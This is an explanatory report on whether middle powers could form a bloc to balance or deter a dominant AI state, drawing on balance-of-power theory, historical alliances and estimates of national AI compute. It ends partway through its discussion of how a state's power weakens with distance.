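# Bloc formation and deterrence among states with advanced AI

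## What a stable balance means and who holds advanced AI

In international politics, a bloc is a group of states that coordinate on security or pool resources under lasting commitments. NATO, which twelve states founded in 1949, is the standard example. Weaker states have often formed blocs when one state grew strong enough to worry them. Governments and think tanks now ask whether the same could happen over artificial intelligence (AI), where one or two countries are far ahead of the rest, and whether such a bloc could restrain the leader.

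The European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea all do serious work in AI, but none of them is near the front. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries of this sort to work together so that stronger ones could not coerce them individually. A few weeks later *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, named those seven as candidates for a club that would share the cost of building advanced AI. The proposal also describes an easier option for each of them, which is to bargain privately with Washington or Beijing for access to American or Chinese systems. This avoids the enormous cost of catching up but leaves the buyer open to pressure later, and the club won't form if enough of the seven choose it.

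*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, sets a more modest goal for much the same countries: to keep enough capacity and bargaining power to prevent dependence from becoming subordination, without trying to match either superpower. Even supporters of the bloc therefore do not fully agree on its purpose.

The dominant power, or leader, is the state whose AI capability exceeds that of any other by enough to worry the rest. The United States best fits that description now. China may fit it later, and most of the reasoning about blocs would still apply. A middle power has significant economic, technical or military strength but does not lead in AI.

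### The vocabulary of balancing

*Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024) distinguishes two common uses of "balance of power". It can mean any distribution of capabilities among states, or it can mean an equilibrium in which no state is strong enough to dominate the others. Polarity is the number of great powers in the system. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers; the Cold War was bipolar, with two; and the years after the Soviet collapse were unipolar, with one. McCallion notes that in the Cold War, winning or losing an ally mattered less than what each superpower built at home, because there was no third great power whose choice of side could change the balance. If AI stays a contest between two countries, a group of middle powers may have to become something like a third pole before its choices matter much.

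Balancing means resisting a stronger state. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms race, or externally, by forming alliances, as Britain did when it joined successive coalitions against whichever power was strongest on the European continent. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, as Italy did by entering the Second World War beside Germany in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. Hedging, which falls between the two, means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on any one of them. Yugoslavia did this for decades after its break with Stalin in 1948, taking American aid and later mending relations with Moscow.

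Deterrence means preventing an act by threat, and it takes two forms. Deterrence by denial convinces the other side that the act would fail. France built the Maginot Line in the 1930s to make a German attack across their common border hopeless, but Germany went around it through Belgium and Luxembourg. Deterrence by punishment threatens ruinous retaliation if the other side acts. Each Cold War superpower kept nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and answer it. Punishment appeals to the weaker party because it does not require equal strength. McCallion counts nine nuclear powers and argues that each can deter its rivals whatever the exact size of its arsenal. It is much less clear whether AI gives anyone a comparable threat.

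### Three things people mean by "stable"

A stable balance can mean peace (no major war), independence (no state dominates the rest) or cohesion (a bloc keeps its members). Much confusion in the debate comes from switching between these meanings, because a system can easily be stable in one sense but not another.

Europe had independence without peace for long stretches. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany twice in the twentieth century all tried to dominate the continent, and in McCallion's account coalitions of threatened states defeated every attempt. Those coalitions had to fight some of the worst wars in European history. Eastern Europe had peace without independence between 1945 and 1989. It saw no major war, but for most of that time Moscow decided who could govern in Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. In July 1914, Europe's alliances had cohesion but did not keep the peace.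 Germany stood by Austria-Hungary and France stood by Russia, and their loyalty turned a quarrel over Serbia into a general war.

Cohesion need not be permanent, either. The alliance of America, Britain and the Soviet Union fell apart within a few years of beating Hitler, but it had already done its job. Middle powers should worry, however, that a system of states can avoid domination by any single power while some of its members lose their independence. Before the First World War no single power dominated Europe, yet empires had absorbed Poland, Estonia and Latvia, as McCallion recalls.

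American strategists mix up these meanings in a dispute that McCallion describes. "Primacists" think the world is most stable with the United States firmly on top, while "restrainers" think that seeking such a position overextends the country and provokes others to combine against it. McCallion is a restrainer himself, so he has some stake in the claim that balancing works. Primacists are talking mainly about peace, while restrainers are predicting whether other states will accept a loss of independence. Both could be right, since a world with one dominant AI power might be peaceful but very unequal, and trying to make it more equal might be dangerous. States that arm for defence can look to their rivals as if they are preparing to attack, which leads the rivals to arm too. Theorists call this the security dilemma, and it applies to defensive AI blocs as well.

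### How AI capability is distributed

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many developers keep such models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so customers never hold the model and can lose access overnight. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), so anyone with enough compute can run it and nobody can recall the copies.

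Most figures on which states have advanced AI come from two sources. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects its estimates of national shares of compute on its *Geopolitics of AI* page. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, takes its list of models from Epoch. For planned spending, *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection, but this is a second-hand figure from a trading-news site, and only its rough size deserves trust.

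| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by where it has ended up since 2022 (estimate of October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 (count of February 2026) | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Stanford HAI; Brookings |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud and internet firms, 2026 (projection) | $764 billion | $102 billion | Heffernan |

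Another common figure, used by ECFR, is that the United States and China together host 90% of the world's compute. It seems to come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which in May 2025 put about three-quarters of the performance of large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that estimate, gives these as shares of its own dataset, which is incomplete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which reuses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The newer estimate uses customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The two estimates measure different things, so the fall from 15% to 10% is not evidence that China's share shrank. The American share does seem to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何映辰, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese press, reported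 from the same Epoch release that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, but its chips are weaker.

About 18% of the Epoch total remains for countries other than the United States and China. Middle powers cannot count on all of that. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, on an American export rule of November 2026, estimates that Chinese firms get two-fifths of their AI compute by renting it through the cloud, and much of the rented hardware is in third countries such as Malaysia. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These uncertainties about China are large, but they do not change the ranking, since doubling China's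 share would still leave it below a third of the American share.

Counting models is a cruder measure. Epoch's staff choose which models are "notable", count a model for any country where at least one of its authors works, and keep adding to the list after the year ends. That is why Brookings, citing South Korea's science ministry, can give 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for the same year in which Stanford HAI counted 50, 30 and five. The ratio of American to Chinese models is almost the same in both counts. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, but the two countries' models are closer in quality than that gap would suggest. La Opinión Coruña's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026) reported in June that ten of the twenty strongest language models on one widely used index were American, nine Chinese and one French. Stanford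 HAI (2026) put the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7% in March. That score is based on which answers people prefer, though, and can miss differences on harder tasks. A joint American and British assessment, which Heffernan cites, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Heffernan also reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that puts the overall American lead at about six and a half months.

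The investment figures somewhat overstate the US lead over China, because the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. For other countries, the main point is the scale of American spending. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Brookings gives a headline figure of 30 billion euros in public and private money for the EU's programme of AI "gigafactories", which equals about two weeks of the five firms' spending at the third-quarter rate.

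### The levels at which states hold power

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and no country comes close to covering them all. The five levels that matter most for a bloc are chips, data centres, models, talent and adoption.

Countries depend on one another for AI chips. The American firm Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading chip. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, materials and memory that the American industry cannot do without. Each of these is a potential chokepoint, a supply others need that one state or firm can withhold. China's own production is small, and Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

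Data centres are more lopsided. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, places three of the sixty largest in China. Talent is more evenly spread. Stanford HAI finds that the United States has more AI researchers than any other country, but that the number moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017. TIME cites an analysis in which China produces far more top researchers. China may be ahead in adoption, at least in factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Brookings.

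Advanced AI is owned mostly by firms. Five American companies had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A state's control depends on whether it can give orders to the firm, the site or both. Liu and Turobov therefore distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies occupy one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither link alone gives a government control. A tally of a prospective bloc's assets can therefore overstate what its governments control.

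### What a balancing bloc needs

A bloc that is to check a dominant AI power has to meet five conditions.

A bloc will form against the leading AI state only if its members fear the leader more than they value its help, and more than they fear anyone else. This is difficult because states in different places see threats differently. McCallion observes that even within NATO, eastern members fear Russia more than western ones do. Japan and Germany may likewise disagree about which AI power is the main threat.

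A middle-power bloc needs enough combined strength, and its share of the world's compute, which is less than 18%, will not provide that alone. The case for such a bloc therefore has to rest partly on chokepoints, talent, or a goal well short of parity.

The bloc also needs cohesion, because a leading state can make each member a separate offer. The United States is already recruiting through its supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, and China through the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has joined both. Each new member adds resources but makes cohesion harder to maintain, because its government might prefer a private deal.

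The fourth condition is a credible threat, by denial or by punishment. Credibility depends on resolve as well as resources. Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, wore out Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in turn because its people cared more about the outcome than the invaders did. But a threat to withhold chip-making machines would hurt the sellers too, so the leader will question whether they would carry it out.

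Finally, the bloc needs time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, new computing capacity doubles every nine months. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the tender for them at the end of July 2026, a gap almost long enough for two doublings.

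## When states have combined against the strongest power

Political scientists have argued for decades about when governments fear a leading state enough to combine against it. Most of their evidence concerns armies, fleets and territory, and it only partly supports the common belief that states combine against the strongest power.

### Power, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz gave that belief its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so a state under attack has to rely on itself and on whatever allies it can find. If one state becomes much stronger than the others, they cannot be sure how it will behave in ten years, and any state that helps it win may be its next victim. Waltz therefore expects weaker states to join the weaker side when they have a choice. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes his summary that in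 international politics "success leads to failure". In Waltz's account, a balance results from each government looking after itself, even if none of them wants one, much as a market price results from buyers and sellers who were not aiming at it.

Waltz gives no date by which the coalition has to appear, which makes his theory hard to refute. Still, the Cold War fits his theory poorly. In 1945 the United States was by far the strongest state in the world, yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all became its allies. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt explained this by arguing that states balance against threat, which depends on four things: a state's total power, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive others think its intentions are. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it had a huge army in the middle of Germany,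 while the United States was across an ocean. Walt's theory also accounts for the lopsided coalitions of the two world wars, in which countries kept joining the side against Germany after that side was already stronger.

Walt tested the theory mainly on some three dozen alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. Schweller reports that Walt also found little sign that economic and military aid wins allies. The theory's weak point is that nobody has fixed weights for the four parts of "threat". Perceived intentions are especially open to interpretation. A historian who already knows which side a country chose can usually find evidence that it feared the other, so it is much easier to explain past alliances this way than to predict new ones.

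Robert Kaufman challenged Walt's argument by pointing to the 1930s, when the Western democracies were slow to resist Hitler although, in Kaufman's view, the danger was plain. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. Steven David argued that leaders of fragile states often fear a coup or a rebellion more than any foreign army. Such a leader may side with a threatening great power to stop it from backing his enemies at home. David explained Egypt's move to the American side in the 1970s, and Ethiopia's to the Soviet side, in this way. Some of this fits Walt's theory, since a ruler who deals first with his most dangerous enemy is still balancing against a threat. But David's argument means that the threats to a country as a whole are a poor guide to what its government will do.

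Schweller thinks both camps misunderstood bandwagoning. They treated it as giving in to a threat, so they argued only about how often frightened states do it. He defines it as joining the stronger side in the hope of gain, which requires no threat. On this view, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get something they want. The Soviet Union made its pact with Germany in August 1939 partly out of fear, but it also gained eastern Poland and freedom to act in the Baltic states. Schweller argues more broadly that a theory based on satisfied states will fail to explain how dissatisfied ones behave, and their choices often matter most.

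Statesmen have tended to expect bandwagoning. Dean Acheson told the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe might follow. The count-duke of Olivares, who ran Spain's government, made a similar prediction about the Spanish empire in 1635. Leaders who think like this will fight for allies of little value, because they imagine each loss will set off the next.

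Waltz would expect other states to combine against a leading state sooner or later, even if it were distant, friendly and generous. Walt would expect this only if the leader became aggressive. Schweller would say it depends on which of the other states are content with what they have, because the rest might join the leader for a share of the gains.

### Two great powers or several

The same scholars disagree about how many great powers make the world safest. Waltz preferred two. When only two states can seriously hurt each other, each knows whom to watch, and neither can count on another state to contain its rival. They balance mostly by building up their own strength, which is more dependable than relying on allies. With five powers, it is harder to tell who will support whom, so governments are more likely to miscalculate.

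Deutsch and Singer took the opposite side in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They call a system stable if no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur, a definition that combines peace and independence. Their case starts from the number of pairs of states, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 because each of *n* states has *n* − 1 others to deal with and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice. The table adds two consequences. One is the share of its attention each power can give to each other power, if it divides its attention equally. The other is the number of different two-member alliances the rest could form against a leader.

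| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each other power | Possible two-member alliances against a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 6 |

Deutsch and Singer conclude that more pairs of states mean more chances for common interests, so a country's opponent on one question may be its partner on another. They also conclude that with more powers, each government has less attention for any single rival, and they think a conflict cannot escalate far unless it takes up a certain minimum of a government's attention. In an arms race between two powers, every new weapon on one side is aimed at the other, whereas among five powers, each need treat only part of a rival's build-up as aimed at itself.

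The number of pairs alone does not prove any of this, because each pair is also a possible quarrel, and whether more pairs mean more danger depends on how wars start. If the danger of war within a pair is proportional to the attention its members give each other, and five powers each divide their attention equally among the other four, then each of the ten pairs carries a quarter of the danger of a two-power world. The total is two and a half times as high. But if a war needs both governments to be absorbed in the quarrel, the danger depends on their two shares of attention multiplied together. Each pair then carries a sixteenth of the danger, and the ten together carry 10/16, or about 63%, of the two-power figure.

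The formula also treats all powers as equals. It gives ten pairs for five powers of the same size, and also ten when one of the five is stronger than the other four together, though the prospects for a coalition are completely different. It counts six possible two-member alliances against the leader, regardless of whether any of them would be strong enough or whether their members would keep their word. (Models that treat alliances as a network examine which links would last.) Deutsch and Singer conceded that in their own model even a system of many powers destroys itself in the long run. They claimed only that this takes longer than in a tightly divided two-power world.

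In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder describe two ways alliances go wrong when there are several great powers. In "chain-ganging", named after prisoners shackled together, an ally drags its partners into a war they would rather have avoided, because none of them can safely let it be destroyed. Their example is 1914. In "buck-passing", each country leaves the fight to the others, hoping to save its own strength. They cite the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would stop Germany.

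Christensen and Snyder argue that similar countries made such different mistakes only 25 years apart because governments' beliefs about warfare had changed. Before 1914, most general staffs expected that whoever attacked first would win quickly. On that view, an ally under attack might collapse within weeks, so its partners had to move at once and without conditions. After four years of trench warfare, French and British leaders expected defenders to hold out, so they thought they had time to let others do the early fighting. Both beliefs proved wrong, since attackers got stuck in 1914 and broke through in 1940.

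A bloc that guards against one of these failures makes the other more likely. An unconditional promise of help makes it hard for members to stand aside, but it also lets the most reckless member decide when everyone fights. A heavily conditional promise protects cautious members but gives them an excuse to do nothing. Both problems are milder when there are only two great powers, because a superpower can survive the loss of almost any ally and can't leave its rival for someone else to confront. They are more serious for states that would have to combine to match a leader.

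### Armies, navies and the leading power

After the Soviet Union collapsed, no coalition of great powers formed against the United States. This puzzled many scholars, who expected states to combine against the strongest power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that it should not have, because scholars had drawn that expectation from wars on the European continent and then applied it to the whole world, where the leading state has usually been a sea power rather than a land power.

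Levy and Thompson distinguish two systems. In the European system, the leader is the state with the dominant army, a position that Spain, France and Germany each held at different times. In the global system, the leader is the state with the dominant navy, and usually the leading economy as well. They identify this state as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today. From the twentieth century onwards, they count air and space power along with sea power, because states use all three to control routes and areas that belong to nobody.

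The study covers about five hundred years. It compares how concentrated power was in each system with what the other great powers did: whether they allied against the leading state, how large those coalitions were, and how often they allied with the leading state instead. It uses regression analysis to test whether a stronger leading state attracts more opposition. Because the study counts alliances among great powers, it does not measure what small states did or what any state did alone.

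European great powers often allied against a state that threatened to dominate, but being the strongest power on the continent was not enough to provoke a coalition. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against leading land powers that were further from it.

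In the global system, Levy and Thompson found far fewer coalitions against the leader, and concentration of power had the opposite effect. The more naval power the leader held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. If Waltz's mechanism worked everywhere, a growing lead should have made opposition more likely in both systems.

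The explanation is that armies threaten what states care most about, their territory and their form of government, more than navies do. A large army can invade a country, occupy it and replace its rulers. A navy can blockade and bombard a country but cannot govern it. Sea powers have historically kept smaller armies and wanted access to markets more than land in Europe. Levy and Thompson say that other governments may resent the terms of trade, but much less than they resent an invasion. They quote Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that militarism encroaches on "social and political freedom" and British "marinism" does not.

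A leading sea power can also be useful to other states. It tends to keep trade routes open and set up rules that benefit them, and it can support a continental state against the dominant land power or an older rival. Levy and Thompson add that a state may join the side it expects to win in order to share the spoils, a motive Schweller also describes.

States have sometimes combined against a sea power. By the end of 1780 Britain was at war with France, Spain, the Dutch Republic and its own American colonies, and had no major ally. Sea powers are more dangerous to one another than to land powers. England and the Netherlands, both trading states with strong navies, fought three wars between 1652 and 1674.

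Levy and Thompson write that a dominant sea power leaves alone the territory of "other leading powers in more developed areas". But Britain and the Netherlands, the two model sea powers before the United States, ruled enormous populations in India and Indonesia. The theory is reassuring for states strong enough to make conquest unattractive, and it isn't obvious that every middle power is that strong.

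The two halves of the result are also hard to separate. In 1701 England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs formed the Grand Alliance against Louis XIV. For Austria, this was both a coalition against the leading land power and an alliance with the leading sea powers. Austria far more likely joined because it feared France than because it liked the maritime states. If most alliances with sea powers arose in this way, their frequency is weak evidence of how other states would treat a sea power when no land power frightened them. The closest case is the period after 1991, when NATO survived the disappearance of its enemy, but that is only one example. Only a handful of states have led at sea in the five centuries covered, so the evidence is more limited than the length of the period suggests.

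### Blagden's objections

David Blagden raised three objections in correspondence that the journal *International Security* published in 2011. The most basic is that island geography, rather than sea power, may explain why some leading states frighten others less. Britain is an island, and the United States has oceans on two sides and no strong neighbour. It is hard for such a country to send an army to conquer another great power, and hard for another great power to invade it, so it would be less frightening as a leader even if it had never built a large fleet.

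The other two objections concern measurement. One is that navies differ in reach. Some can only defend their own coast, while others can land troops across an ocean. Imperial Japan, an island state, used its first-class navy to conquer much of East Asia. The other is that a count of alliances leaves out internal balancing. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet with Britain in mind. This was among the most expensive challenges ever made to a leading sea power, and no list of alliances would show it.

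Levy and Thompson answered him in the same journal and held to their main claim. The Dutch Republic, one of the leaders on their list, supports them against the point about islands, because it was a leading sea power with long land frontiers. A French army crossed those frontiers in 1672 and nearly destroyed the country. But the Dutch are one case, and the two longest-lasting leaders, Britain and the United States, both had water around them. With so few leaders, statistics cannot separate the effect of being a sea power from that of being hard to reach by land.

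Levy and Thompson asked whether states ally against the leading global power, and their evidence on that question stands. But they also note that states may answer a threat by arming, allying or both, so their result does not show that states accept a dominant sea power. Some may have resisted it alone through internal balancing, that is, by building up their own strength. This is hardly more encouraging for a prospective bloc, because a country that arms on its own has not joined one.

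The choice between the two explanations also matters for forms of power other than ships. If states tolerated sea powers because those powers wanted trade rather than land, they might also tolerate any leader with commercial aims. If instead they tolerated sea powers because an ocean lay between them, they would not extend that tolerance to a form of power that crosses oceans easily. Which description fits AI is a separate question.

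### Beyond modern Europe

Even the European half of the record may be unusual. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues studied eight cases from more than two thousand years of history, including the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and East Asia under Chinese predominance. They found no general tendency toward balance. In some systems one state was held in check for a long time, but in others one state absorbed the rest or dominated them for centuries.

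Seven large states competed in China's Warring States period, and several times some of them combined against Qin, the most dangerous, as Waltz would have predicted. The coalitions kept falling apart, partly because Qin bribed and threatened their members and made separate bargains with them. By 221 BC Qin had conquered all six of the other states.

Around 200 BC, the kings of Macedon and Syria were threatening smaller Greek states, including Rhodes and Pergamum, which sent envoys to ask Rome for help. This was ordinary balancing against the nearer danger, but it also brought Rome, a distant republic stronger than either king, into Greek affairs, and within about sixty years Rome controlled Greece.

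Wohlforth and colleagues found several obstacles to a balance. Each threatened state preferred that others do the fighting. Governments were often unsure which neighbour was the real danger until it was too late. Copying a rival's military reforms would have upset powerful people at home. Each conquest strengthened a conqueror that could administer the new territory, but one that could not was soon overstretched. A balance also sometimes returned because a new power entered from outside the system, which no one inside it could arrange.

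Europe may have been lucky in two ways. Its would-be conquerors found it difficult to absorb large foreign populations, and states at the edge, such as Britain and Russia, could bring in strength from outside the continent. Because these conditions were local, a theory based on the European wars would not apply generally.

The Chinese and Greek cases also show why it helps to separate what states attempt from what they achieve. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books, distinguishes theories of balancing, which explain how states behave, from theories of power balances, which explain how evenly power ends up distributed. Balance-of-power theory in the strict sense claims that the behaviour produces the outcome. Nexon concludes that the evidence goes against treating balance as the normal condition of world politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009),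 a short note on the review, he allows that a weaker version might survive, but only by giving up the link between Waltz's mechanism and the result Waltz expected. States resist strong neighbours quite often, but that doesn't mean they will succeed.

Levy and Thompson don't go as far as Nexon. They still think the core of the theory is sound for Europe, and perhaps for other self-contained continental systems, though the Chinese case is an obvious problem for extending it beyond Europe. But like Nexon, they reject the claim that a leading power always provokes a coalition strong enough to stop it.

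### Why a single superpower is hard to balance

In a world with one superpower, a coalition also has to be larger to match the leader. Suppose that allies' strength simply adds up, an assumption that favors the coalition. If the leader has a share *s* of total strength, the coalition needs *s*/(1 − *s*) of the rest to equal it. Against a leader with 30% of the total, it needs 43% of the rest, so most countries can stay out. Against one with 40%, it needs two-thirds. At 50%, it needs every country, and a single refusal leaves the leader ahead. Each government can work this out, and it knows that if it commits early and the others hesitate, it will face the leader's anger alone.

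*The Security Curve and International Politics*, a 2011 article, turns the idea into a prediction about timing. It starts from a disagreement among three groups of realists, who explain international politics mainly by power. One group thinks that states have good reason to gain as much power as they can. Another thinks that expansion is usually futile or self-defeating. The third expects a lone superpower to be secure. The article argues that each group is right about a different stage of a state's growth. At first, a growing state becomes safer because others want it as an ally. Past a certain point, it frightens them, its allies leave and its enemies arm. If it gets through that stage and keeps growing, resistance becomes hopeless and other states have to come to terms with it.

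A coalition is then likely to form only in the middle stage, and nobody can tell in advance where that stage begins or ends. Levy and Thompson found that coalitions formed against European land powers only when one came near to dominance, which fits the lower limit. Ancient China suggests that the upper limit is real. But a theory in which a state is safe, then in danger, then safe again as its power grows can fit almost any history, unless the levels of power at which these changes should occur are specified beforehand.

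In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt argues that lesser powers will worry about a single superpower but will find it harder to act together against it. He thinks "hard" balancing, with arms and military alliances, is unlikely unless the superpower makes a major effort to expand. He expects "soft" balancing instead, in which states use diplomacy and institutions to restrict the superpower without confronting it. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the American invasion of Iraq. They denied Washington the Security Council's approval, but the invasion went ahead a few weeks later.

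Walt also expects states of different sizes to behave differently. Medium powers may ally with one another to depend less on the leader, which is close to what supporters of a middle-power AI bloc propose. Weaker states are more likely to ally with the leader, because they want its protection against a neighbour. He doesn't count this as bandwagoning, which he still expects to be rare, since these states are balancing against a threat closer to home. Whatever it is called, this makes them harder to recruit into a bloc against the leader. A superpower will prefer to deal with countries one at a time or in temporary coalitions, where it can more easily get its way, while weaker states will prefer permanent bodies that give them a vote.

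Walt distinguishes what is true of any lone superpower from what is specific to the United States. The arithmetic of coalitions would be the same for any leader with the same share of power, but distance from other powers varies by country. The United States has two land neighbours and is an ocean away from every other great power, while China shares land borders with fourteen countries, including India and Russia. A dominant China would probably meet more resistance from its neighbours than an equally dominant United States has met from its allies, judging by Walt's test of proximity and Levy and Thompson's distinction between armies and fleets. Some countries far from China might then see less reason to join that resistance.

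## How AI differs from territory as a source of power

Most of the evidence on when states combine against a leader comes from contests over land and sea. An invader could capture only some parts of AI, rivals can copy it much faster than a fleet, and outsiders cannot see the most advanced work. The table compares AI with three older sources of power on six properties, each of which affects how much other states fear a leader or how long it stays ahead.

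| Question | Land | Naval power | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an invader seize it? | Yes, and hold it for generations | Ships and ports, but trained crews are hard to replace | Seldom, and locks may make a captured warhead useless | Buildings and chips, but staff can leave and operators can erase models |
| Can rivals copy it? | No | Yes, over years, with shipyards and crews | Yes, if they can get plutonium or enriched uranium | Yes, often within months |
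| Does distance weaken it? | Heavily | Less than it weakens an army | Hardly, for long-range missiles | Hardly, for services and attacks over the internet |
| Can rivals see it? | Yes | Mostly | Tests, yes; warhead numbers, only roughly | Data centres, yes; unreleased models, no |
| Can a supplier withdraw it? | No | Partly, by closing bases or stopping fuel | Only where one state relies on another's weapons | Yes for hosted models and new chips, no for published models |
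| How fast does a lead expire? | Over generations | Over years or decades | The American monopoly lasted four years | A given capability spreads within months, but the leader may stay ahead |

### What an invader could capture

For most of history, a state that conquered farmland gained its harvest. Scholars disagree about whether a conqueror can still profit from an industrial country. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied foreign rule over industrial societies, including the German occupations of both world wars, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that, leaving aside the cost of the war, an occupier could profit if it was ruthless enough to suppress opposition and force people to work. In his view, modern economies make this easier because people who don't grow their own food must work or starve, and cameras and databases help the police more than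 the resistance.

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) found two weaknesses in that record. First, Liberman could study only conquered countries, and a population unwilling to fight an invader is probably also easier to exploit afterwards. Britain, which Germany failed to subdue in 1940, is not in the sample. Second, the only case after 1945, the Soviet empire, looks unprofitable. In 1988 a report put Moscow's subsidies to its East European allies at $17 billion a year, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier.

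Brooks then argued that conquering a knowledge-based economy would bring poor returns even if nobody resisted. The most skilled people are the most likely to leave. Machines that the conqueror ships home are worth less without the workers who know how to run them. Investors will not fund risky ideas under a ruler who can confiscate the proceeds, and firms innovate less when superiors supervise everyone closely, as an occupier would want to. Brooks didn't think any of these points was decisive alone, and he deduced them rather than observing them in a new set of military occupations.

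They fit AI well, though, and chip factories best. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said an invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, software and spare parts. He had an interest in saying so, but the Netherlands faced a similar but milder problem in 2025. The Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from the firm's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers warned of shortages.

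AI could also weaken part of Brooks's argument. As machines do more of the skilled work, a conqueror loses less when skilled people flee, and AI makes it cheaper to watch those who stay. A trained model is also portable, unlike territory. An occupier that reached a data centre before the staff erased the files could copy the model onto a few disks and take it home.

Still, chip factories, data centres and power stations stand on some state's territory, so that state can tax them, seize them or cut their electricity. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would take 25% of Nvidia's revenue from H200 chips sold to China. Ireland all but stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin to the grid for several years from 2021 because power was short. An enemy can also bomb such sites, and a chip factory is easy to ruin even if it is too delicate to capture. A rival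 therefore has less reason to invade for profit than it did when wealth came from farmland, but more reason to destroy what it cannot take. A middle power that hosts a foreign company's data centre gains some leverage over the company but also becomes a target.

### How far power travels

The economist Kenneth Boulding coined the term "loss-of-strength gradient" in 1962 for the way a state's power declines as its forces move farther from home. According to Military Strategy Magazine, he used the idea in the Cold War arms debate, where he thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to build more missiles.

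In the simplest version, a state with strength *A* at home loses a fixed amount *k* for every thousand kilometres, so it has *A* − *kd* left at a distance of *d* thousand kilometres. It can overpower a country of strength *B* only if *A* − *kd* is greater than *B*, which means that *d* must be less than (*A* − *B*)/*k*. Suppose the leader's strength is 100, a middle power's is 60, and *k* is 10. The leader can then overpower the middle power only within 4,000 kilometres. If *k* falls to 2, the limit becomes 20,000 kilometres, which is halfway round the world, so the leader can overpower the middle power wherever it is.

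By 1965, Boulding himself thought that cheaper transport and longer-range missiles were flattening the gradient. K. Webb replied in 2007 that any such flattening is temporary, according to the Military Wiki, which also quotes Boulding. Scholars still argue about this. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on whether equal or unequal power causes conflict generally overlooks the gradient.

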